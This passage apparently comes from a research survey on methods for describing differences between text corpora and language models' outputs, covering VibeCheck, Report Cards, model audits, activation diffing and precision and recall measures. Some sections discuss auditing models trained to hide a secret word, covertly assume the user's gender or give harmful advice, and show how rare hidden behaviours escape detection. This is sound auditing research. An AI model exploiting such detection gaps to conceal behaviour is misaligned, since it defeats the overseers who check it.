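The method always accepts a better set of concepts and sometimes accepts a slightly worse one, so it produces a collection of plausible sets instead of one best set. The share of these sets that contain a concept indicates how sure one can be of it. With about five concepts and five rounds, each text needs about 25 queries, compared with hundreds or thousands for a long fixed list.

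In a test on hospital notes, Feng and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on five facts about the patient, such as whether the patient smokes or is retired. With 400 notes, the method predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five true concepts from the start. It also returned many versions of the smoking concept, because they fitted the data equally well. An algorithm that returns a single list would have picked one and given no sign of the alternatives.

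With enough data, the search provably converges on the most predictive concepts, even if the language model's proposals are poor. But the proof takes the model's answers about each text as given, so it does not account for errors in those answers.

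## Describing how two language models' outputs differ

When A and B are the outputs of two language models, the researcher generates the corpora instead of collecting existing text. The researcher can hold the topic fixed by giving both models the same prompts, and can generate more text if there is too little. But a difference between the models can appear only if some prompt elicits it.

Showing that two models differ takes more than one answer from each. Researchers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* complained that a single output from one model could as easily have come from another. One researcher had asked her husband and a student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand to find rare behaviour. Model comparison systems therefore look for differences that recur across many prompts.

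### VibeCheck

VibeCheck (Dunlap et al.) describes differences as axes, each with a low and a high end. GPT-4o reads five prompts at a time, along with both models' answers, and lists the axes on which the answers differ. After four batches, VibeCheck keeps the axes that came up most often.

Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, then judge new pairs of answers on each axis. As in the 2022 system, each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so one judge's clear verdict stands if the other judge reports a tie, and opposite verdicts result in a tie.

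An axis is kept only if the judges' agreement reaches a kappa of 0.2 and the separability score reaches 0.05. Both thresholds are low. A kappa of 0.2 is not far above chance, and a separability score of 0.05 means that one model ranks higher than the other in only five more pairs per hundred. Even on the use of personal pronouns, which a program could count, the judges' kappa was only 0.32. Dunlap and colleagues also want axes that matter to users, but instead of filtering for this, they ask GPT-4o for informative axes and assume that the axes it proposes are informative.

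A logistic regression then uses the scores on the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which answer. VibeCheck gives GPT-4o the pairs that the regression got wrong and asks for new axes. Like the replacement step in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, this directs the search towards what the existing descriptions don't explain. Dunlap and colleagues usually ran three rounds, and found that new axes stopped helping much after three to five.

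The main test of VibeCheck used Chatbot Arena votes in which Llama 3 70B competed with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. On held-out pairs, VibeCheck's ten best axes identified the model with 80% accuracy and predicted which answer the user preferred with 61% accuracy. Ten generic axes that GPT-4o had listed in advance also predicted preferences with 61% accuracy, but identified the model with only 72% accuracy. After one round, VibeCheck identified the model with only 69% accuracy, so its advantage over the generic axes came from the later rounds.

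The axes themselves are still informative. Llama made more jokes, used more bold text and examples, and commented less on ethics, all of which correlated with winning votes. This might help explain why users rated it about as highly as models that scored higher on standard tests. But Dunlap and colleagues warn that a trait may correlate with votes without causing them, because an accurate answer can also seem more engaging.

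VibeCheck also compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics problems that both had solved, so that correctness could not explain the results. It identified the model 97% of the time and predicted the preferred answer 73% of the time. On image captions by two other models, it identified the model 99% of the time and predicted the preferred caption 89% of the time. But the preferences in these tests came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the higher figures may only show that language models judge by style more consistently than people do.

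To see what VibeCheck misses, the researchers compared its axes with the findings of an earlier study, in which 200 people read questions with answers by ChatGPT and by humans. The axes matched eight of the study's ten findings. The two missed findings were that ChatGPT may invent facts, and that ChatGPT keeps to the literal question while people digress and pick up on hidden meanings. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the misses to the proposer, which is itself a GPT model and may share these weaknesses. Invented facts are also hard to detect from the text alone, because a made-up citation looks much like a real one. Three of VibeCheck's ten axes (longer, more thorough and more comprehensive answers) matched the same human finding, so the axes overlapped.

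### Describing each model separately

Comparing nine models pair by pair takes 36 comparisons. Comparing a model with several others at once can reduce that number. The language-model baseline of Jiang and colleagues does this by listing properties of one model's answer that the other models' answers to the same prompt all lack.

Another way is to describe each model separately. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a model's answers to a short quiz and summarise its strengths and weaknesses in a subject. Claude adds to the summary after each further quiz and condenses it when it becomes too long. Summaries written from all the answers at once tended to be too general. In one mathematics summary, Claude reported that the model had trouble with combinatorics, and the model then failed a new question about choosing three playing cards of different suits.

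To test whether the cards are specific to each model, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B two cards and two models' answers to three new questions, and asked it to match them. In high-school physics, it was right 73% of the time with the cards and 59% with a few sample answers from each model instead. But a simple rule, matching the higher-scoring answers to the model with the better overall score, was right 70% of the time. The cards beat this rule by at most three percentage points in any of the seven exam subjects, so Llama may have learned little more from them than which model was stronger.

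On questions about risky attitudes, such as whether a model would consent to becoming less helpful or honest, sample answers worked much better than cards (90% to 95%, against 74% to 80%). This is probably because many models use stock phrases that identify them, and the cards deliberately omit style. When Yang and colleagues removed the models' phrasing and kept only the content, the cards did best.

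### Auditing a modified model

Neither VibeCheck nor Report Cards tests whether a reported difference could be due to chance. Pope and colleagues consider this a serious gap for audits, in which someone has modified a model and wants to know what else changed. Such changes may be small, and false alarms are harmful.

The proposer, GPT-5, writes a description of up to 100 words for each *context*, a group of prompts on similar topics. Its instructions are to favour content over style. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next, then receives the description and a held-out prompt with one model's answer. Without being told which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model rather than the modified one.

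A description passes if these ratings separate the two models better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of descriptions. The researchers also calculate an AUC on answers from other contexts to check whether the difference extends beyond the topic where GPT-5 found it. Each description costs about nine cents to write and test.

"Describing differences between text distributions in natural language with language models" tests its method on known differences by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with and without an instruction to answer as a person with one of 36 traits. The prompts used for each trait were written for the other 35. When the trait was belief in Hinduism, one prompt asked whether the model would call same-sex attraction natural. The original model replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions, while the instructed model discussed the Vedas and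 dharma. The method's description of the difference correctly mentioned a Hindu perspective.

On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed the test, with a mean AUC of 0.94 in their own context and 0.88 in the others. In every run, at least one description named the trait the researchers had planted, but only 65% of the contexts produced a description that named it. About a third of the descriptions therefore passed without naming it, and these still had a mean AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the ones that did.

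This is probably because the instruction added a trait and also made the model speak as a person with opinions, whereas the original often called itself an AI. A description that mentions only this second difference can separate the models whatever the trait is. A stricter test would have both models play a person and give only one of them the trait. With either test, a significant result shows that a description helps tell two models apart, but not that it identifies the cause.

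The rate also varied widely around the 65% average. Descriptions named the desire to influence the world in 88% of contexts, but opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%, or three or four of 35. A user who did not already know about that trait would have to notice those few among more than 30 other significant descriptions. Pope and colleagues think the model tended not to express this view at all. Atheism, at 48%, was hard to find because it shows only when a prompt touches on religion. More varied prompts would help with atheism, but probably not with a view the model tends not to express.

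These percentages depend on what counts as naming a trait, which was decided by a language model. Two of the researchers checked 60 of its decisions. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, and with the model 77% and 83% of the time. The model was therefore about as reliable as a person, but it isn't always clear whether a trait has been named.

### Side effects of three real modifications

Pope and colleagues then applied the method to three modified models, using three sets of prompts. Persona contains statements that a model might agree or disagree with, BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed over three runs:

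| Modification | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

In the first modification, *reasoning distillation*, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. According to the descriptions, the new model keeps to the question, reasons step by step, and more often rejects harm and deception. The researchers did not expect the ethical change, and suggest it came from DeepSeek-R1's training on human feedback. But the original was a base model that often went off topic, so training on almost any set of careful answers might have had a similar effect.

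For *knowledge editing*, the researchers changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by altering its weights. A conventional test, which measures how likely a model is to answer yes or no to each Persona statement, showed almost no change (0.015 on average), but the model's longer answers changed much more. It often turned prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, and it brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. When it completed sentences about entertainers, it described them as exiles, political prisoners or assassination victims. One of the ten edits had named Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler died, so that edit had probably affected unrelated subjects. The description of the entertainers had an AUC of 0.88 in its own context but only 0.56 elsewhere, so it should not be read as a general description of the model.

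The third model was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It seemed unchanged on the Persona prompts, but on BOLD it more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. The effect was mild, since no description had an AUC above 0.64. None of the descriptions from BOLD mentions Harry Potter, so a reader would have to know about the unlearning to guess what caused these side effects.

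The counts in the table depend on the verifier. When two other models replaced Qwen, the average number of passing descriptions for the edited model fell from 29 to 14 with one and 17 with the other. But the order of the modifications was the same with all three verifiers. The unlearned model came last even though the researchers collected the most ratings per description for it (400, compared with 200 for the edited model and 120 for the distilled one), so a weak test does not explain its position.

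### The prompts limit what can appear

Someone who tested the unlearned model only on Persona would have concluded that it had no side effects. Kempf and colleagues report a case in which even a broad set of prompts was not enough. They used a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. This version and the original model both answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat.

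Neither a language-model method nor one based on a sparse autoencoder found the assumption. Both correctly reported that the new model's answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, but these differences were only a side effect of the training. The researchers later found that the answers had never stated the assumption. Few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to state it, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. Better proposers and verifiers would not have helped, because the assumption did not appear in the text they were comparing.

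A filter may remove differences that appear only rarely. Kempf and colleagues also examined a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. Their language-model method correctly described it as giving unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This description applied to 17 of the 500 held-out prompts (3.4%) and pointed to the right model every time. Its separability score is therefore 0.034, and VibeCheck's threshold of 0.05 would have discarded it. An auditor who cares about rare but serious behaviour should not rank or filter descriptions by their average effect alone.

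Common differences are much easier to find. In a comparison of two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both methods reported that the newer one used more tables, a change Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Prompts about investing would have elicited the harmful financial advice more often, but a researcher would have to suspect the problem to choose them. Pope and colleagues suggest starting with a broad set of prompts and letting the program add more in areas where the models differ. This could help detect narrow side effects if the first round of outputs contains some trace of them.

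### Comparing models on existing text

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models without prompting them. It runs both models on the same 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other documents, and records the probability each model gives to every word, given the words before it. The model that gives higher probabilities to the actual words in one kind of text is better at predicting that kind of text.

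For each word, the researchers append the two models' probabilities to an embedding of the word in its context and train a sparse autoencoder on the result. They give the probabilities extra weight because two numbers would otherwise have little influence next to the embedding's 768. The autoencoder's features then tend to group words that are used similarly and on which the models differ in the same way. The researchers keep the features with a large enough gap between the models and use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name each one from up to 50 of the words that activate it most. They correct or discard poor names by hand.

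The method can reveal differences that are not visible in an overall score. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicts the documents worse than the base version overall, but it predicts conversational phrases better. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size have almost identical overall scores, yet comparing them produced more distinct features than any other comparison, many of them involving details such as tabs, quotation marks and commas.

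A model that predicts a word well in someone else's text may not use it more often in its own. To test this, Tjuatja and Neubig had the 13-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models write 500 texts each without a prompt, and counted how often eight strings from the features appeared. Six were significantly more frequent in the output of the model that had predicted them better. This is encouraging, but single strings are an easy case, and the test does not show whether a model that better predicts a broader trait also shows more of it in its own writing. The choice of documents also limits the findings, as the choice of prompts does in other methods.

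### Looking inside the models

Methods that read a model's internal activations can find differences that never appear in its answers. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the modified model's and had another network put the result into words. This revealed the secret for most of the models, and often worked best at positions before the user's prompt, which the prompt cannot influence. In a test on models trained to give harmful advice, three methods that read activations received average grades of 3.55, 3.18 and 2.67 out of 5 for identifying the training. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80, although it was limited to five prompts, far fewer than the systems above use. Jiralerspong and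 Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extend the approach to unrelated models by training a network on the activations of both, with some features reserved for each. In Qwen3-8B they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and strengthening or weakening it changed the model's answers on sensitive topics. In an artificial test with known differences, reserving features recovered more of them but usually also produced more false positives. All these methods need access to the models' activations, so outside researchers cannot use them on models available only through an API.

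## Measuring precision and recall

A system that compares two corpora can report differences that don't exist or miss ones that do. *Precision* is the share of reported descriptions that state a real difference, and *recall* is the share of real differences that the system reports.

Suppose that a researcher has a language model write two sets of airline reviews and plants four differences. A has more complaints about legroom, rude staff and lost luggage than B, and it is more often sarcastic. A system then reports eight descriptions of A:

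| Reported description | More common in A? | Planted difference it matches |
|---|---|---|
| mentions lack of legroom | yes | legroom |
| says the seats are cramped | yes | legroom |
| describes rude cabin crew | yes | rude staff |
| says the staff were insulting | yes | rude staff |
| mentions missing baggage | yes | lost luggage |
| is more than 100 words long | yes | none |
| mentions a delayed flight | no | none |
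| complains about the food | no | none |

Six of the eight reported differences are true of the data, so precision is 6/8. Only five match a planted difference, so precision against the planted list is 5/8. Those five cover three of the four planted differences, all but sarcasm, so recall is 3/4.

The two precision figures differ because A's reviews are longer, a difference the researcher never asked for. Perhaps sarcastic complaints take more words. A generator can hardly change one property of a text without changing others, so a list of planted differences nearly always omits some real ones. Scoring against that list counts the omitted differences as errors when they are found, which understates precision. The recall of 3/4 also covers only the planted differences. Nobody knows how many others the texts contain, so recall of all real differences is unknown.

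Repetition also distorts precision. If the researcher merges the two descriptions of legroom and the two of rude staff, four of the remaining six descriptions are true, and precision drops from 75% to 67%. A system can therefore raise its precision by adding reworded copies of the description most likely to be true.

Precision also depends on what a description is meant to describe. HypotheSAEs reported that Republicans in Congress more often said "I ask unanimous consent". *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) rejects this finding as spurious, despite a p-value below 0.001. The finding is correct for the two sets of speeches but misleading about partisan rhetoric.

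### Top-k accuracy

Many papers report *top-$k$ accuracy*, the share of corpus pairs for which at least one of a system's top $k$ descriptions matches the reference answer. This resembles recall, but equals it only if each pair has exactly one real difference. In the airline example, the first description alone would give a perfect score, though it covers only one of the four planted differences.

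Top-$k$ accuracy also rises with $k$. For the best 2022 system, it was 24% with only the top description and 57% with all five, from the same output. A user who doesn't know the answer gets five descriptions with no indication of which is right, and precision could be as low as one in five. VisDiffBench, a benchmark for sets of images, also uses top-$k$ accuracy. Pope and colleagues found that every run named the planted persona at least once, which is a similar measure with $k$ as high as 35.

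### Where the right answers come from

Planted differences, as in SynD5 and the persona tests, give a known denominator for recall. However, someone wrote each of them as a short phrase before any text existed, so they are all easy to put into words, and most are strong. Real differences may be weak and hard to put into words. Using existing labels avoids the need for artificial text. Jiang and colleagues used film genres, and the tests of predicate recovery used topic labels. But labels cover only the differences that someone chose to record.

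Differences that people find are closer to what users want. VibeCheck matched eight of ten findings from an earlier human study, a recall of 80%. People also miss differences, so this recall measures agreement with human readers and doesn't count discoveries they overlooked.

Direct measurement is the most certain source of evidence where it is possible. A program can count tables or words without error, but someone has to think of counting them. Direct measurement can therefore confirm a reported difference, which helps measure precision, but it can't list everything the system should have found.

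A planted difference may also fail to appear in the texts. This seems to have happened with the version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither of the methods tested by Kempf and colleagues detected this assumption. The training had worked, since the model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts used in the comparison as likely to elicit it. The researchers generated 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both the trained model and the original. A judge found the assumption in fewer than 7% of each model's answers. The original model made it more often, but the difference was not significant. A second check with 513 of the most suitable prompts from a larger collection also found no difference.

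Both methods had a recall of 0 out of 1 against the planted list, but there was probably nothing to find in the two corpora. The 7% is uncertain because the judge was inconsistent. Two answers about Morocco advised modest dress, "especially for women", in almost the same words, but the judge decided that only one assumed a female reader.

### Deciding whether two descriptions match

Scoring against a list requires deciding whether two descriptions, such as "says the seats are cramped" and "mentions lack of legroom", mean the same thing. Measures of word overlap are little help, because these two descriptions share no important word. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) also reports the objection that such measures assume a single correct answer. Most researchers therefore ask a language model to judge whether the descriptions match.

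How strict the marking instructions are can change the scores considerably. SynD5's strict marking gives no credit for "sports team recruiting new members" when the answer is "sports", but Jiang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-5 use the same pair as an example of a full match. Their scores of 0.75 to 0.90 for recovering genres and tones are therefore not comparable with SynD5's 27%. They also used newer models and easier corpora.

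Grader errors also favour systems that report long lists. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated pairs. If a system missed a difference but reported 20 other descriptions, the chance that the grader accepts at least one of them as a match is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%. With five descriptions, it is 10%. Two systems should therefore report the same number of descriptions when their recall is compared.

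*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked its grader, GPT-4o, against people on 100 pairs of hypotheses. GPT-4o agreed with people 89% of the time on whether two hypotheses concern the same feature, and two people agreed with each other 92% of the time. It did less well at rating how correctly a hypothesis states the feature's effect. On a five-point scale, 78% of its ratings were within one point of the human consensus, while the two people were within one point of each other 97% of the time.

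The predicate-recovery tests check whether two predicates are true of the same texts, which avoids having to judge whether they mean the same thing. But predicates with different meanings, such as "mentions legroom" and "mentions a tall passenger", could fit almost the same reviews.

### Five measures that need no list of answers

Someone who compares two real models has no list of their differences. Kempf and colleagues therefore propose five measures that judge only the descriptions a system reports. Two of them are the frequency and accuracy that they prefer to a single combined score. If the judge finds the trait more in the expected model's answer in $n_+$ of $n$ held-out pairs, and more in the other model's answer in $n_-$, then

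$$f = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad acc = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}.$$

Their own results show how the combined score, $f \cdot (2 \cdot acc - 1)$, can hide the difference between a reliable trait and a weak one. The table shows descriptions from two of their three experiments. One compares Qwen 2.5 7B with a version trained on risky financial advice, and the other compares a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the stable release. "LM" marks the method that uses language models throughout and "SAE" the one based on a sparse autoencoder:

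| Description | Method | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | LM | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Qwen: gives counter-intuitive, potentially harmful advice | SAE | 17.2% | 96.5% | 0.16 |
| Qwen: makes up facts | LM | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| Qwen: gives much shorter answers | LM | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| Gemini: uses tables | LM | 11.4% | 96.5% | 0.11 |
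| Gemini: uses clear headings and sections | LM | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.35 |

The second and third rows have almost the same combined score. But if the judge finds potentially harmful advice in one of two answers, the retrained model almost certainly wrote that answer, whereas more than a quarter of the answers in which it finds made-up facts came from the original model. The first row states the problem most plainly but has the lowest score. It rests on only 17 pairs, but if the trait were equally common in both models, the chance of finding it in the retrained model's answer in all 17 would be about 1 in 131,000.

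The first two rows also show that a description's frequency depends heavily on its wording. Both describe the bad advice the model learned to give, but the broader phrase applies to five times as many pairs.

A program can count tables, which provides a check on the judge. The two Gemini versions differ by 10.6 percentage points according to the judge's verdicts, and by 13.2 according to the program's count (0.7% against 13.9%). The researchers also confirmed by counting that the preview used equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, in more of its answers (11.1%, against 5.2%).

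The next two measures are ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4. *Interestingness* is how valuable it would be to know about the difference, assuming it is real. *Abstraction level* is how far the description generalizes beyond particular words and symbols. For example, "uses tables to present organized and structured information" scored 3.0 for abstraction, and a description of the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table scored 1.33.

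The interestingness ratings are hard to trust. A plain description of harmful advice scored 2.67, while the autoencoder method's description scored 4.33 for saying that the model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. The connecting words don't obviously make the finding more valuable. Kempf and colleagues say that only the relative rankings are informative, but this ranking seems backwards.

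The fifth measure, the *acceptance rate*, is the share of descriptions that the judge finds supported by the same answers the system used to write them. A low rate shows that a system writes descriptions its own evidence contradicts. A high rate is weaker evidence than high precision, because the system has already seen the answers and the judge may be wrong about them.

None of the five measured recall, and Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot detect missed differences. Running two methods reveals some of them. Only the language-model method reported that the retrained Qwen gives shorter answers, although the average length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. Only the autoencoder method explicitly reported the extra mathematical notation in the Gemini preview. Counts confirmed both differences, and there may be others that both methods missed.

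### Why two comparisons of the same methods disagree

Across the three experiments, Kempf and colleagues found the two methods about equal in accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language-model method produced more abstract descriptions (average ratings of 3.8 to 4.3, against 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder) and usually had a higher acceptance rate. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found that the autoencoder did better, but the two results conflict less than they seem to.

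The earlier advantage was clearest when one model was compared with nine others, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time. Jiang and colleagues also measured *coverage*, the share of prompts for which at least one description fits the target model's answer and no other model's. The autoencoder had higher coverage against nine models, but similar or slightly lower coverage with only two corpora. The studies therefore mostly agree on two-model comparisons.

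The language-model baseline also improved. In the earlier study, one version summarised the differences in batches of 100 prompts and then summarised the summaries. Another sorted the differences into exactly ten clusters and named each cluster from five examples. Kempf and colleagues let the number of clusters vary and dropped any cluster without a clear direction. They also changed the autoencoder method to produce 40 descriptions instead of ten, and gave the reader model each prompt along with the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means different things after different questions.

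The earlier study's main measure was the average rate difference per description, which is higher for a method that reports only a few large differences than for one that also reports smaller ones. Jiang and colleagues compared LLaVA-NeXT, a model that also handles images, with Vicuna 7B, the model it was trained from. The autoencoder method produced four valid descriptions, with rate differences of 15.9, 5.1, 1.4 and 1.3 points. A language-model method produced six, with differences of 7.0, 5.3, 4.7, 2.3, 1.7 and 1.1 points. The averages are 5.9 and 3.7, but the totals are almost equal, at 23.7 and 22.1. If all ten differences are real and distinct, the language-model method has higher recall despite its lower average.

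### How rare differences go missing

A proposer can only describe what is in its sample. If a trait occurs in a share $r$ of texts, a random sample of $n$ texts contains no example of it with probability $(1-r)^n$. For the harmful advice, at 3.4%, and a sample of 20 texts, this is

$$0.966^{20} = 0.50.$$

Half of all such samples contain no example, 35% contain exactly one, which could easily look like a quirk of that text, and only 15% contain two or more. With five texts per sample, as in the 2022 system, 84% of samples contain no example. A sample needs 87 texts to have a 95% chance of including the trait at least once. If the trait appears in one text out of a thousand, the sample needs about 3,000 texts.

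Drawing several samples helps. With ten samples of 20 texts, the chance that at least one contains two or more examples of the trait is about 80%. But a proposer limited to one description per sample will probably describe the length of the answers, which differs in most pairs, rather than bad advice that appears only twice. Kempf and colleagues' method avoids this problem by listing every difference in each of 1,000 pairs and then grouping the differences. At a rate of 3.4%, about 34 pairs would show the harmful advice, enough to form their own group.

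A long context window solves the sampling problem but not the problem of competition. That may be why the language model's findings changed when Jiang and colleagues reshuffled the texts in their test, which had ten planted texts among 1,000.

In a larger test, they split 10,000 texts into ten batches and asked for up to ten correlations in each. Some of the planted texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, some explained the rules of baseball in slang, and some argued for conservative economics in an academic tone. The table shows in how many of the ten batches the model found each planted combination, depending on the share of planted texts:

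| Planted combination | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At 1%, a batch contained about ten planted texts of one kind. The model was shown all of them but found the combination in only 19 of 40 attempts. At 0.2%, it succeeded once. The limit of ten answers per batch may partly explain this, since an ordinary collection has plenty of more common correlations to report.

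The autoencoder method counts how often every pair of features occurs together, so the order of the texts doesn't matter. It recovered the planted combinations, but its test was easier in one respect. The method passed if relevant pairs appeared anywhere among those above a threshold, and the researchers recognised them by keywords such as "slang" and "baseball" in the feature names. A user who didn't know what to look for would have to pick the relevant pairs out of the list.

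Because the model's failures vary from run to run, repeating the search raises recall. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a difference and the runs are independent, at least one of ten will find it 97% of the time. More runs also produce more false descriptions, so a user who pools them needs a stricter test afterwards.

### HypoBench and later benchmarks

HypoBench tests recall under controlled conditions. Seven of its 194 datasets come from real tasks, such as detecting fake hotel reviews, and the rest are built from known rules. In one artificial task, the system reads posts labelled with the writer's party and has to find which opinions determine the label. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from corpus comparison because the aim is to explain an outcome. But when there are two labels, the texts under each label form a pair of corpora, and the rule is a set of planted differences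 between them.

Their main measure on these tasks is the *hypothesis discovery rate*, the share of true features found multiplied by how correctly the system states their effects. If $Z$ is the set of true features, $\hat Z$ the set of reported ones, and $M_r(z)$ the grader's rating of feature $z$ from 0 to 1, then

$$\mathrm{HDR} = \frac{|\hat Z \cap Z|}{|Z|} \cdot \frac{1}{|\hat Z \cap Z|}\sum_{z \in \hat Z \cap Z} M_r(z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in \hat Z \cap Z} M_r(z).$$

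This is recall with partial credit. A system that finds three of four features, with ratings of 1, 1 and 0.5, scores 0.625. False reports cost nothing, so a system that listed every property in the texts could score well. (The paper abbreviates the feature discovery rate, the first factor, as FDR, which usually stands for the false discovery rate.)

Liu and colleagues ran HypoGeniC, the method that revises descriptions based on its errors, with four language models. With one true feature and no noise, the best model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 93.8%. Its score fell to 40.0% when the researchers randomly changed some labels, and to 38.3% when they added irrelevant features. Rules that combined two features were no harder than single ones, but the best score on the most complex combinations was 38.8%. All four models also did worse when the texts only implied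 a feature instead of stating it. These models are older, but OpenAI's o3 also averaged only 0.52 on a subset of the tasks.

Part of the score comes from guessing. On two tasks, college admission and shoe sales, all the models scored above 50% at the easiest level without seeing any data. They could presumably guess that good grades help an applicant. Liu and colleagues then reversed the admission rules, so that an F in mathematics got a student admitted. Most of the models still found simple reversed rules from the data, but the average score fell below 15% on more complex ones. So a planted difference that anyone would expect is a poor test of whether a system uses the texts.

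Nobody knows the full answer for the real tasks, so Liu and colleagues measured how well a language model predicts the labels from the descriptions. A small model fine-tuned on the same kind of data scored 84.7%, and the best set of descriptions scored 8.7 percentage points lower. The descriptions may have missed some differences, but the fine-tuned model may also rely on patterns that nobody could put into words. On texts from other sources, the gap disappeared (78.0% for the descriptions and 77.3% for the fine-tuned model), so at least some of what the descriptions missed was probably specific to the original data.

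Later benchmarks are further from corpus comparison. *Before the Action* (2026) takes 988 cases from expert documents and ranks 15 language models by comparing their hypotheses in pairs. This separates the models more finely than scoring each hypothesis against a rubric, but a ranking doesn't measure precision or recall. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) again uses known answers, since the underlying mechanisms of its scientific datasets are fully specified.

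*Searching for What Matters* (2026) counts a correct claim towards precision even if nobody planted the effect it describes. Duplicates count once, and recall covers only the planted effects. The benchmark uses tables of data instead of texts, with 351 planted effects across 15 tasks. To check a claim, the evaluator changes the variable in question, uses the equations that generated the table to produce new outcomes for 60,000 cases, and compares the result with the claim. The best system had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.51. In most of its failures, it identified a relevant variable but got the form of the effect or the conditions wrong.

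The equations aren't necessary for this in text comparison, because a description of two corpora makes no causal claim. Careful readers could check every reported description, planted or not, against the texts. In the airline example, this gives 6/8 instead of 5/8.

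## Vague, trivial and spurious descriptions

A description can be true and still tell readers little. Two of the six true descriptions in the invented airline example, for instance, are repeats. A description can also mislead readers, possibly because of its wording, a third variable that differs between the corpora, or the verifier.

### Faults in the wording

Kempf and colleagues give "produces better responses" as an example of a description that is too broad. It may well be true, but a developer learns nothing from it about what to keep or change. The test is what the user would do differently after reading a description. In Zhong and colleagues' ratings of significance, "asks for a more durable product" scores one point out of two, because it gives some idea of how to improve the product, but not enough to act on.

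Other descriptions are too narrow. For the mathematics lessons, Xu and colleagues' adjusted method returned one about "extended classroom discussions about units of weight". The rates at which it applied to the better and worse teachers differed by only 0.6 percentage points, so it may reflect a few lessons that covered weight. The remedy is to test a description on texts about other subjects. In Pope and colleagues' tests with planted personas, descriptions that named the persona had an AUC of 0.96 on their own topics and 0.92 on others. For descriptions that did not name it, the AUC fell further, from 0.90 to 0.82.

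A description may also restate how the corpora were built, as "achieves higher scores" did for the essays. To find such descriptions, someone can read only the account of where the texts came from and mark every description they could have written from it.

The problem is harder to spot when one description combines several claims. One of Zhong and colleagues' examples from airline reviews is "mentions the hidden fees and poor customer service at the airport". Suppose that 20% of A and 5% of B mention hidden fees, that 30% of each complain about service, and that the two complaints are independent. A verifier that accepts either complaint would say yes to 44% of A and 33.5% of B, and one that requires both would say yes to 6% and 1.5%. With enough texts, the description passes either way, although complaints about service are equally common in A and B. Testing the claims separately would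 show a difference of 15 percentage points for fees and none for service.

Paraphrases make a list of descriptions seem to contain more findings than it does. The D5 system reported both "the rude and unprofessional attitude of the staff" and "the staff being rude and unhelpful". In an early trial on clusters of Wikipedia text, about a third of GPT-3's valid descriptions were variations on another valid one. To reduce repetition, Pope and colleagues have the verifier score the same texts for every description, then group descriptions with similar scores and keep a few representatives. This avoids judging whether two phrases mean the same thing, but it could merge different traits that usually occur together, such as length and caution in answers.

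### How a vague description passes

A phrase with no clear meaning may pass verification instead of fitting A and B equally well, because the verifier has to give an answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying an ambiguous criterion must choose one interpretation. Even "mentions people" is ambiguous. Zhong and colleagues ask whether it is true of "I woke up this morning", which mentions only one person, the speaker.

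Suppose the verifier rates longer answers as more helpful, and A's answers are longer. The description "is more helpful" will then pass, and it will pass again on held-out texts because the verifier has the same bias there. A reader may conclude that A's model solves more problems, even though the test only measured length.

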